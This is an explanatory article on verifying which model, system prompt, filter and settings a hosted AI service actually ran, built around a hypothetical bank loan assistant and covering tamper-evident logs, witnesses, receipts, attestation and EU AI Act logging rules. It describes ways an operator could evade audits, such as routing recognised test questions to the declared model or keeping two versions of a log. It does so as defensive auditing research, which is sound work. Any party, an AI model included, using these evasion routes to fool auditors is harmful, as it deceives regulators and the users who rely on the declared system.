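# Auditing which components of a deployed AI system actually ran

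## What it means to show that a component ran

Most people who use a large AI model don't have a copy of it. They send text to a company's servers and get back an answer under a model's name. Auditing which components ran means checking from outside whether that name is accurate, along with whatever else the company declares about its system. The operator ("prover" in cryptography) runs the system and makes these claims, and the auditor ("verifier") checks them. The auditor may be a customer, a regulator or an outside evaluator, and usually can't see the source code or the inside of the model.

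Anyone who runs a calculation on a stranger's computer has to decide whether to believe the result, so the problem is older than AI. Hosted AI makes it worse because one name covers many parts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the model, its standing instructions, the document search attached to it, the misuse filters, the settings, the hardware and the serving software. The operator can change any of these whenever it chooses without changing the name. A public model name only routes a request to a service, so an auditor can't use it to refer to one exact file, as an audit of ordinary software does.

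A component is any part of the system that an operator can claim to have used. Substitution means running a different component from the declared one, on purpose or by mistake.

### A loan assistant

Suppose a bank puts a chat assistant on its website, and an applicant types, "I earn 2,400 euros a month. Can I borrow 20,000 over five years?" A small program called the request router reads the question and picks one of two language models, a large one for questions about loans or a small, cheap one for questions about opening hours. The bank's software then places a system prompt in front of the question. The applicant never sees this prompt, which tells the model things like which loans to mention and which personal questions to avoid. The model drafts an answer, and a safety filter, itself a small model, reads the draft and blocks it if it contains unlawful or misleading advice.

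The bank has told its regulator four things, any of which could be false: every loan question goes to the large model, this model runs at 16-bit precision (each of its numbers takes up 16 bits of memory), the system prompt is the version the bank's lawyers approved in March, and the filter checks every answer.

| Declared | What might run instead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for loan questions | The small model, an older release, another company's model | Lower cost, heavy traffic, a bug in the router |
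| 16-bit precision | The same model at 8 bits | Half the memory |
| The March system prompt | An edited version, or none | A hurried fix, an intruder |
| Filter on every answer | A looser filter, or one that lets drafts through when it times out | Faster replies, a fault |
| One routing rule for everybody | A rule that spots the regulator's test questions | Passing the audit |

Cost is the motive that researchers study most. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sells access to a model with 405 billion parameters but serves one with 70 billion. It also describes a more innocent case, in which a provider under heavy load sends requests to whichever variant has room and the customer still gets the wrong model. The last row of the table matters most for a bank. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*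 (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "fairwashing" for a provider that runs a biased model for its users and an unbiased one while under audit. Outsiders have caught deployed services running something other than what they declared.

### Five claims that sound alike

"The safety filter ran" can mean at least five things. In order of increasing strength:

1. Installed: the filter's files are on the bank's servers.
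2. Loaded: a server has read those files into working memory.
3. Executed: the server has run the filter on something.
4. Handled this request: the filter ran on the draft written for this applicant.
5. Made a difference to this answer: without the filter, the applicant would have read something else.

A system prompt or a file of model parameters is data and does not execute by itself, so saying that it "executed" means that some program used it in a computation.

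Software security already has official terms for the lower levels of evidence. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the parts of a program. CISA's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, distinguishes a "deployed" inventory, which lists the software present on a system, from a "runtime" inventory, which comes from watching the system at work and can record which parts are active. CISA notes that some of the detail in a runtime inventory appears only after the system has run long enough to exercise all its functions. If a week of monitoring shows no trace of the small model on loan questions, the reason may only be that traffic was never heavy that week.

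The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has extended such inventories to AI. Its voluntary list of minimum elements includes the models in a system, the flow of data between components, and a fingerprint of each model's parameters. If the bank filed an inventory, the regulator would know what the bank says it has installed, but not which components it used to handle last Tuesday's applicant.

Software is commonly installed but never run. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) lists standard reasons a supplier can give for stating that a known flaw does not affect its product. One is that the flawed code is present but can never execute. Examples include an old library that ships with a product although nothing calls it, and an unpatched program kept on disk in case the operator needs to roll back an update. The second example complicates an audit, because the bank's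 previous filter may still be on the server, where a single configuration change could put it back in use. An inventory that lists both versions does not show which one processed the draft.

People most often overestimate their evidence when they infer that a component executed because it was loaded. In remote attestation, an outside party sends a device a random number, and protected hardware or code on the device returns an authenticated measurement of the software in the device's memory. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) lists four possibilities that this measurement does not rule out: the software may never run, it may start but not finish, somebody may have altered it between execution and measurement, or the reported output may have come from somewhere else. The paper also describes an earlier design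 that measured the code and then jumped straight to its first instruction. This guaranteed only that the code started, because malware could interrupt it a moment later without the outside party finding out.

Their remedy is a proof of execution, which *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) applies to neural networks on small devices. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge and names the function to run. A protected part of the device's chip monitors the run and produces a proof only if the function finishes undisturbed. The proof ties together the challenge, the exact code, the supplied input and the output, so nobody can reuse an old proof or attach a proof to a different answer. *VECODI* lists the forgeries that such a proof must exclude: an output produced without a run, a run on another device, a run with another model, and a run that stopped early or used other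 code. Showing that a component "handled this request" requires excluding all of these. The same definition applies to the bank's system, but the mechanism may not work there, because the chips in *VECODI* have tens of kilobytes of secure memory and a model with 70 billion parameters fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits.

To test whether a component "made a difference", one would keep the request and every random choice fixed, remove or replace the component, and see whether the answer changes. The result depends on the alternative: the large model may have made a difference compared with the small one but none compared with last year's release. How much the result matters depends on what the component is for. A filter that passes a harmless draft has done its job without changing the answer, and the regulator should not object. But if the bank runs the filter in a trial mode, where its verdicts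 are recorded and nobody acts on them, the filter is installed, loaded and executed on every request without protecting anyone. For a filter, the useful claim is therefore that its verdict controls what the applicant sees, including when the draft is harmful.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside, it is a long chain of arithmetic arranged in layers, where each layer takes the numbers from the one before and computes new ones. The numbers that training has fixed are the weights. They make up most of what engineers call the model's parameters, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The numbers computed along the way for a particular input are the activations. Anchuri and colleagues write the basic step as

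$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

where $a_i$ are activations from the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ are weights, and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function. With incoming activations 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.3, and a $\phi$ that turns negative numbers into zero, the new activation is 0.7. One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass. The full list of activations from it is an execution trace, a term that also covers the record of steps in an ordinary program.

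Nearly every weight takes part in nearly every forward pass. An auditor can ask which of the bank's two models ran, but a single model has no separate modules of the kind an inventory lists.

A forward pass ends with a probability for every possible next token. After "You could borrow up to", the model might give 60% to "20", 30% to "15" and the rest to other tokens. The software then draws one token at random in these proportions, which is called sampling, appends it to the text and runs the next forward pass. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. With sampling, an applicant can ask the same model the same question twice and get two different answers. Even at temperature zero, different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, which can change the choice between two tokens with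 nearly equal probabilities. An auditor who reruns a question and gets a different answer therefore can't conclude from that alone that a different model ran.

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A simple 8-bit scheme might allow only multiples of 1/127, so a weight of 0.34 becomes about 0.339. Quantizing 70 billion weights this way cuts the memory they need from 140 gigabytes to 70 and changes the model's answers only a little, so it is a legitimate engineering choice that can also be a convenient way to cheat.

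Some large models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a trained expert router inside the model picks a few of them for each token, say two of eight. The bank's request router, by contrast, sits outside both models and chooses once per question.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into 64 that begin 185f8db3. The digest of the bank's large model, which is 140 gigabytes, is also 64 characters long. Changing one weight changes the digest completely. In practice nobody can construct a second file with the same digest, so a regulator who wrote down the digest in March can recognise the same file in June.

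A digital signature shows who issued a statement. The bank signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text. A signed statement can still be false, but the bank can no longer deny having issued it. An attestation is a signed statement about the software loaded or run on a machine. The signing key is stored in the machine's hardware, ideally where the operator can't access it.

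A digest may not hide a short message. Suppose the bank wants to record today which model handled a request, without revealing the answer yet. If it publishes the digest of the word "large", the regulator can hash "large" and "small" and see which one matches. So the bank hashes the word together with a long random number and publishes the result, called a commitment. This hides the word until the bank reveals it along with the random number. The regulator then hashes them again and compares the result with the commitment. The bank cannot use the same commitment to claim that the word was "small". Operators can also commit to whole models, and for this Anchuri and colleagues require that no feasible search can find two different models with the same commitment.

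With a Merkle tree, the bank can show that an entry was in a long log without handing over the other entries. For a log with four entries, the bank hashes each entry to get $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$, hashes these in pairs to get $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$, then hashes those two together to get a single root, which it publishes. To show later that the third entry was in the log, it hands over that entry along with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The regulator computes $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then the root, and checks that the result matches the published root. For a log of a million entries, the bank needs to hand over only 20 hashes along with the entry.

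A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The standard toy example has two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds the balls behind their back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours is always right, while someone guessing is right half the time and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ without learning which one is red. In the bank's case, the statement would be that the model it committed to in March, given this question and these random choices, produces this answer, and the weights would stay secret. Cai and colleagues note that such proofs exist for language models but have heavy overhead for large ones.

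### Checking against secrecy

The regulator could rerun whatever it liked if the bank handed over the weights, the system prompt, the filter and the complete logs. The bank has decent reasons to keep these secret. Training the model cost money, and a copy of the weights can leak. People who know the filter's rules can word their inputs to evade them. The logs contain applicants' incomes and debts.

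Kiri and colleagues therefore want a single design to keep the model secret and let a verifier check its results without seeing private input. They also cap the number of queries, because someone who collects enough answers can train an approximate copy of the model. The protocol of Anchuri and colleagues discloses more. The operator reveals selected activations and weights in the clear, which they acknowledge gives away information about the model. Secrecy also affects plain inventories. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), an author who leaves a field blank should state whether the information is unknown or withheld, and a recipient may treat an inventory that withholds essential data as incomplete.

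The regulator also has to keep its test questions secret, because if the bank can recognise them, it can use the declared system to answer them and a cheaper one to answer everyone else's.

### Who might be deceiving whom

With an honest operator, the danger is faults, such as a router sending loan questions to the wrong model or an update reaching only half the servers. Ristea and Mavroudis take this as their baseline case and include routine practices such as staged rollouts, trials on a fraction of users and different versions for different countries. The operator's own records are good evidence here because nobody is forging them, but a faulty router may log the intended model instead of the one that answered.

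A dishonest operator writes those records itself and controls every machine that the auditor's questions reach. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) grades such operators by effort. The laziest swaps the model regardless of who is asking. A more careful one recognises known test prompts and sends them to the declared model. The most ambitious tries to make the substitute imitate the declared model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a service that substitutes on a random share of requests. It treats small shares as the hard case, because most answers are then genuine and the operator still saves money. Anchuri and colleagues also distinguish an operator who runs some other model from one who will fabricate any output and any trace. Their protocol targets the first, and they leave the second as an open problem for language models. How much that matters depends on the operator. A bank that wants to save on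 computing has little reason to fabricate traces if doing so costs more than running the declared model.

An intruder deceives the operator as well as the auditor. Kiri and colleagues assume that malware controls all the ordinary software on a device and reports invented results, so they rely on a small protected area of the chip that the malware cannot reach. They do not consider physical attacks. In this case the bank will cooperate with the regulator, but neither can trust the bank's records without checking them. The intruder may not need to change the model. One sentence added to the system prompt could steer applicants towards a fraudulent lender, and the weights, precision and filter would still match what the bank declared.

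## Logs and digests kept by the operator

The cheapest evidence about which components ran is a log kept by the operator. Most server software already logs every request, and the bank could add the model, the system prompt and the filter's decision to each entry at almost no expense. However, whoever writes a log can usually edit it. Any bank could afford to use cryptography that exposes later edits, but cryptography can't ensure that the original entries are true.

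### A log entry for the loan assistant

When the applicant asks about borrowing 20,000 euros, the bank's server might write this entry (with made-up digests, cut to four characters):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 48,213 |
| Time | 9 June 2026, 14:02:11 |
| Question | commitment 7be0… |
| Request router's choice | large model |
| Weights | digest 9c41… |
| Precision | 16-bit |
| System prompt | digest 03fa… |
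| Random seed | 5518207 |
| Filter | digest e672…, verdict "pass" |
| Answer | commitment b19d… |
| Previous entry | digest 44c8… |

The log records the question and answer as cryptographic commitments to keep them private. The seed is a number from which the software computes all its random choices, so anyone who has it can repeat them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) recommends recording a seed for any automated decision that involves chance. One of its examples is the US government's visa lottery, whose software took random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners.

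Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds, which is far too long to do for every request. A server would compute the digest of the weights once, when it loads the model, and copy the result into each log entry. The digest is therefore evidence of which model the server loaded, but whether that model also handled the request depends on the rest of the bank's software working as declared.

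A log for ordinary software could name each library that a request called and give its digest. The large model has no such parts, so it gets one digest for all its weights. That digest changes as completely when the bank converts the model to 8 bits as when it swaps in a different model. The regulator can learn from a mismatch that the file is different, but not whether the difference matters.

### Chaining the entries

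The last row of the table links each entry to the one before. In a hash chain, the digest after entry $i$ is

$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \,\|\, X_i)$$

where $X_i$ is the entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the small model answered the applicant and the entry correctly recorded this, but in July the bank changes "small" to "large". The digest $C_{48213}$ changes, and so does every digest after it.

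The chain achieves little on its own, because the bank can recompute all the later digests in moments. It becomes useful when somebody outside the bank holds a copy of a digest. If the regulator received $C_{60000}$ on 30 June, the bank can't produce an altered log that leads to the same value.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) considers a logger that nobody trusts and auditors who challenge it. They note that auditing a hash chain takes a lot of data, because to show that an old entry belongs to the chain, the logger has to supply a hash for every entry between it and the digest that the auditor holds. In a log of 80 million events, proving one entry took an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes.

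A Merkle tree over all the entries shortens the proof that an entry is in the log, because each hash in the proof covers an entire branch and each step up the tree doubles the number of entries covered. A log of $2^{30}$ entries, a little over a billion, has 30 levels between an entry and the root. With SHA-256, whose digests are 32 bytes long, the auditor needs $30 \times 32 = 960$ bytes to check one entry. With a hash chain of the same length, the average proof would contain half a billion hashes and take up 17 gigabytes.

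Writing such a log also takes little computation. Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day. It spent 83% of its time signing a new root after every event, and would have reached 10,500 events a second with the signing moved to other hardware. The tree roughly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to 14 gigabytes of log.

They also found a way to search the log without trusting the logger's search results. Each node of the tree carries a summary of the entries below it, and the hashes cover the summaries. If the bank flagged every entry in which the small model answered a loan question, the regulator could ask for all flagged entries and check that the omitted branches contain none. The bank could use the same method to erase old records of applicants' finances and prove that it erased nothing it had to keep. Both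 uses require the bank to flag entries correctly when it writes them.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

The best-known logs of this kind hold the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies two proofs for such logs and illustrates both on a tree with seven entries. The tree's root is the hash of $h_{1234}$ and $h_{567}$, in the notation used earlier for Merkle trees.

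An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, as described earlier for a log of four entries. For the fourth of these seven entries, the proof consists of $h_3$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{567}$.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one unchanged. Suppose the regulator kept the root from when the log had three entries, and the bank now presents a root for seven. The bank sends $h_{12}$, $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{567}$. The regulator computes the old root from $h_{12}$ and $h_3$, and the new root from all four hashes. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions, and the regulator didn't have to read any of them. For a log of $2^{30}$ entries, a consistency proof takes at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

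### Catching a second version of the log

The bank could pass all these checks by keeping two logs, each internally consistent. It would give the regulator roots and proofs from a log in which the large model answered every loan question, and give applicants who asked for proofs theirs from the other log. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not detect a log that shows different versions to different clients, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until someone adds a remedy.

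Any remedy has to bring together roots that different people received. Crosby and Wallach ask clients to pass every signed root to auditors immediately, or the logger to publish its roots where everybody can see them. Newer systems use witnesses, outside parties that countersign roots. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed for the same log. One honest witness is enough to show that the log it sees only grows. To make sure everybody sees the same log, users accept a root only if it has signatures from a set number of witnesses.

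If there are 15 witnesses and users require ten signatures, two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness never does this, so the bank would need five corrupt witnesses to maintain two versions. With a threshold of seven signatures, it would need none, because it could show one version to seven witnesses and the other to the remaining eight.

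Transparency.dev reports that fifteen purpose-built witness devices are in use. Independent custodians keep them, but a single team operates the network, and transparency.dev would like more organisations to run their own. A witness needs only hashes, so the bank could use one without revealing anything about its applicants. For the same reason, a witness cannot detect false entries and will countersign a log full of them.

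### Testing the entry

| What the bank does | Do witnessed roots expose it? | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "small" to "large" in July | Yes | A receipt issued in June |
| Deletes the entry in July | Yes | A gap in the sequence numbers |
| Never writes the entry | No | A receipt held by the applicant |
| Uses the small model and writes "large" at once | No | Another party's records |
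| Skips the filter and writes "pass" | No | Another party's records |

Witnessed roots almost completely address the top two rows. The other three rows matter more in practice, because a bank that plans to cheat will write a false entry from the beginning, and a faulty router produces the same false entry by accident.

**Missing entries.** Sequence numbers reveal missing entries only if they are consecutive and the bank assigns them early, for example when a question arrives, before the router chooses a model. An entry that later disappears then leaves a gap. The bank can hide the gap by giving the missing number to the next applicant, so someone outside the bank also has to keep a record of the numbers.

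In Certificate Transparency, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. If the log's operator can't supply one, it has broken its promise to include the certificate, and the signature proves that it made that promise. The bank could likewise send each applicant a receipt, which is a signed copy of the log entry, along with the answer. The applicant's banking app could store the receipt and request an inclusion proof the next day. If the bank issued two receipts with the same entry number for different questions, the receipts alone would prove misconduct.

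Even if few applicants check their receipts against the log, they will probably expose a bank that omits many requests. If 1% check, the bank can't tell which ones, and it leaves out 500 requests, the chance that none of those 500 applicants checks is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If it leaves out only ten, the chance is 90%, so receipts are unlikely to expose a few omissions.

In *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an individual's proposal for an internet standard, Mih (2026) notes that each signed record can be verified on its own, but a collection of them does not prove that none are missing. Whoever stores the collection can delete records, reorder them or create new ones later. A regulator who accepts records from the bank's own archive therefore cannot tell whether any are missing. Mih's remedy is again an append-only log. Its operator regularly signs the log's current state, and other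 parties check each signed state against the previous one.

If the small model produced the answer but the receipt lists the large one, the applicant has a signed false statement. This could be valuable in court, but only once other evidence shows that it is false. The most promising source of that evidence is a party with its own record of the same event.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built *PeerReview*, a general system for this in networks whose computers belong to different organisations. When one computer sends a message to another, it logs the message and attaches a signed digest of its log. The receiver logs the arrival and sends back a signed digest of its own log. Each side then holds evidence about the other's log, and neither can invent a message from the other, because the entry would lack the sender's signature. Other computers, called witnesses, do more than witnesses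 for transparency logs do. They fetch the entire log, feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the software, and compare its outputs with the recorded ones.

The system would suit the bank fairly well if it rented the large model from an AI company. Every entry marked "large" would then need that company's signed acknowledgement, so the bank could not claim to have sent questions that it had kept for its own small model. The AI company could still answer with a cheaper model. If the bank runs both models itself, it controls the router, the model servers and the filter, and can make their false entries agree. Haeberlen and colleagues say their system can detect only faults that affect a message an honest computer receives. It also can't detect whether a computer reports the outside world correctly; their example is a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

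Replaying the log is the more powerful part of *PeerReview*, but it works poorly for a language model. It requires software that always gives the same output for the same input and seed, and rounding differences between chips can change a model's output. Replay also gives the witnesses access to the inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving any part that handles private information out of the checked software, which would exclude most of the loan assistant.

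In tests, signing added about 1.5 milliseconds per call, which nobody would notice in a chat assistant that takes seconds to answer. But with two witnesses per server, a file server's capacity fell to about a third, because every machine also had to repeat the work of two others. On an email system, five witnesses raised network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second per computer. If two witnesses replayed everything for the bank, a 70-billion-parameter model would have to run three times for each question.

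### Tying a digest to a declared component

A true log entry shows the regulator only that a file with the digest 9c41… produced the answer. Someone must have stated beforehand which model has that digest. Kroll and colleagues propose that an organisation publish a commitment to its decision rules before applying them, in a place that fixes the date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette. For each decision, it then publishes commitments to the input and the outcome. They propose this because people can read a published rule and still wonder whether anyone applied it to them.

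The bank would commit in March to the weights, the system prompt and the filter, and each log entry would refer to these commitments. The regulator could then see whether the bank had declared a new version since then. Kroll and colleagues mention US voting machines as a case where such a check was needed. The law in many places required certified software, but officials ran updated, uncertified versions because they wanted new features or bug fixes. A log of digests would probably expose that sort of substitution, since it can happen without anyone forging records.

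The bank can still publish a commitment that it can't open, or later destroy the random number needed to open it. The regulator would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues answer that a court can assume the missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. Opening the commitments also doesn't show that the committed model produced the committed answer, so they use zero-knowledge proofs to show this.

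If the bank downloaded its large model from a public collection, it also has to check that it got the right file. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who uploaded models under names resembling those of well-known organisations. It also describes a search that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest such collection. With a stolen token, an attacker could replace a publisher's model.

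One proposal is for publishers to sign their models with Sigstore, an existing system for signing open-source software. The publisher creates a temporary key, proves control of an online identity, receives a certificate linking the two, and signs the model. Details of the signature go into a public append-only log, which the publisher can watch for signatures it never made. By checking the signature, a bank can confirm that it has the same version as everybody else, but not that the model is any good.

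Meiklejohn and colleagues report that publishers used Hugging Face's older signing feature for fewer than 2% of the models on the site. Even if publishers signed every model, this would help the auditor of a deployed system only modestly. A signature covers the file as published, and the bank may then convert that file to 8 bits, train it further or load a small file of extra weights on top of it. Each of these changes produces a model that the publisher never signed, so the bank would have to record every step and sign the results itself.

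An AI bill of materials is supposed to record how a model was trained. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes it as a document tied to the model's digest that lists the training data, procedure, computing power and compliance information. According to Aguirre and Millet, such a list is harder to verify for a model than for ordinary software. Given the source code, an auditor can often rebuild a program and compare the result with the published file. Retraining a model from the same data and code can produce different weights, and retraining a large model costs far too much. The bill of materials may therefore be false even if the digest is correct.

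Their prototype therefore has a security chip on the training machine sign a record of the inputs and outputs. The published version covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with publicly available data on one company's cloud, and no outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet also note that a provider can pass an audit with one model and then deploy another, and that no one can detect the switch from documents about the first model.

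### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require many operators to keep logs. Its duties for "high-risk" systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the new dates apply to both providers, who put a system on the market under their name, and deployers, who use it. The bank may be both. Whether its assistant counts as high-risk depends on whether it assesses applicants' creditworthiness or only explains the loans on offer.

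Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

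None of these articles expressly requires a record of which model version handled a request. The only detailed list of log contents is in Article 12 and applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. It covers the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act also requires version information in a system's technical documentation, but this is a declaration, like the inventories above. A regulator could argue that the log must show when the model changed, because nobody can identify a substantial modification otherwise. This is a reasonable reading of Article 12, but the text is unclear enough that a bank could disagree. Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains, witnesses or receipts, so an ordinary editable file could satisfy it.

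Technical standards may settle some of this. Data Protection Report explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish, and that a provider who follows the published standards will be presumed compliant. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so operators can't count on further delay if the standards are late.

According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly. If the bank launches its assistant in 2026 and replaces the large model in 2028, the regulator may have to establish what changed and when, using logs that the Act did not require the bank to keep at the time.

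## Hardware reports of which software and weights were loaded

Witnesses and receipts can stop the bank from changing a log entry later, but the bank's own software still writes the entry. With remote attestation, a chip in the server records the software that the server loads and signs the record with a key the bank can't read. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the bank's account of its own machines.

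### Measuring each program before it starts

A server starts up in stages. A small piece of built-in code starts a larger program, which starts the operating system, which starts the bank's software. For attestation, each stage hashes the next program before starting it and sends the digest to a register, a small protected store in the chip. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only submit a digest, and the chip then computes

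$$R_i = H(R_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i)$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the register's current value and $d_i$ is the new digest. The formula is the same as for a hash chain in a log. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts.

Suppose one server runs three programs of the loan assistant, and ignore the earlier stages. With made-up values, cut to four characters, the register changes like this:

| Program about to start | Its digest | Register afterwards |
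|---|---|---|
| (restart) | | 0000… |
| Request router | 51ab… | $H$(0000… ‖ 51ab…) = c7d2… |
| Model server | 8e09… | $H$(c7d2… ‖ 8e09…) = 1f64… |
| Filter | e672… | $H$(1f64… ‖ e672…) = a93b… |

If the bank started a looser filter instead, the register would end at a different value, say 5b17…. To get from there to a93b…, the bank would need a digest that gives a93b… when hashed with 5b17…, and in practice nobody can find one. The bank also can't start the declared filter first and the looser one afterwards, because a fourth update would change the register from a93b… to another value.

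To get a report, the auditor sends a fresh random number $n$, and the chip returns

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(R_3, n)$$

where $k$ is its private key. The auditor checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer and compares the register with the value that the declared programs should produce. Since $n$ is new, the bank can't send an old report from March.

The fourth update in this example happens only if the operating system measures every program it starts. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how Linux does this. Linux hashes the files covered by a policy and adds each digest to a list and to the register. The auditor checks the list against the register, then reviews each entry in the list. Files outside the policy are not recorded, so the auditor has to read the policy too.

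### Protected memory on CPUs and GPUs

The register records each program as it starts. On an ordinary server, an administrator could later alter the model server in memory without changing the register. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected mode of a processor that prevents this. It encrypts a program's memory and stops all other software on the machine, including the bank administrators' tools, from reading or changing it. Early versions such as Intel SGX protected single programs and had too little memory for most AI models. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system.

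Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which the CPU's protection doesn't cover, so NVIDIA has added a confidential mode to its Hopper and Blackwell chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that a GPU in this mode encrypts its traffic with the CPU and with other GPUs, and issues its own signed report. The auditor then has to check two reports from two manufacturers. The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) simplifies this by making the GPU check part of the measured software. The model server starts only if the GPU passes, so an auditor who has verified that software doesn't need to check the GPU's report separately.

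The protection reduces throughput only slightly when a GPU handles many requests at once. Cai and colleagues served a model with 8 billion parameters from one Hopper GPU, with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 tokens a second to 943. With a single request it fell by 15.4%, but a busy service rarely handles one request at a time.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, measured a loss of 1–3% on Blackwell GPUs with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. They traced much of the larger loss to the many small instructions sent from the CPU to the GPU. In a test program that imitated text generation, each step used about 181 instructions, and protection added at least 12 microseconds to each instruction. Protection made the step take 2.4 times as long, but only 4% longer once the program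 sent all the instructions as one bundle. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also found that Blackwell GPUs calculate at almost exactly their normal speed in confidential mode and that the link to the CPU causes the delays. A bank that refuses attestation because of the slowdown therefore has a fairly weak excuse, although it may have to rework its software.

### From the weights to an answer

The model server hashes the weights when it loads them and adds the digest to a register or to a free field in the report, because the weights are data and no stage of the startup measures them as a program. In Imamura's example, the bank has to disclose the server's code but can keep the weights secret. The auditor believes that the weights have digest 9c41… because the hardware report identifies the server's code, and anyone can read that code to see how it computes the digest.

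This adapts a method for separate programs to a neural network by treating the network as one large file. If the model is a mixture of experts, the digest covers every expert and the expert router, but it can't show which experts handled a token. The digest can also miss a change of precision, because some servers can convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits while loading them, which leaves the file on disk and its digest unchanged. The auditor would notice the change only if the measurements included the server's settings. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* covers this case, because its attestation includes the commands that start each program.

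The bank could still keep one attested server for the regulator and answer applicants with the small model on another machine. To rule this out, the model server creates a key pair inside the protected memory and puts a digest of the public key in the hardware report. Only that server can sign with the private key.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use such a key to sign every answer. In simplified form, the signature is

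$$\sigma_{\text{answer}} = \mathrm{Sign}_{k'}\big(H(\text{system prompt},\ \text{question},\ \text{weights},\ \text{answer}),\ n\big)$$

where $k'$ is the server's private key and each item in the hash can itself be a digest. If the applicant's answer came with this signature, the regulator could check that the large model had produced it from that question under the March system prompt. Duddu and He also run a second model that checks each answer for leaked private data. The server signs its verdict together with a reference to the answer it judged, which is close to what the regulator needs for the bank's filter.

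Hashing the weights at startup took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At that rate, the bank's large model would take more than eight minutes. In the main test, getting a hardware report for each computation added about 0.1% to the running time. Signing with the server's own key, which the hardware had attested once, added at most 0.005%.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails. It presents a prototype of the isolated test environments that the EU's AI Act calls regulatory sandboxes. The prototype ties each output to a hash of the weights and records every action and whether the rules allowed it. Several regulators can check this evidence independently without seeing the weights, and producing it added less than 1% to the running time.

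### Systems in use and in development

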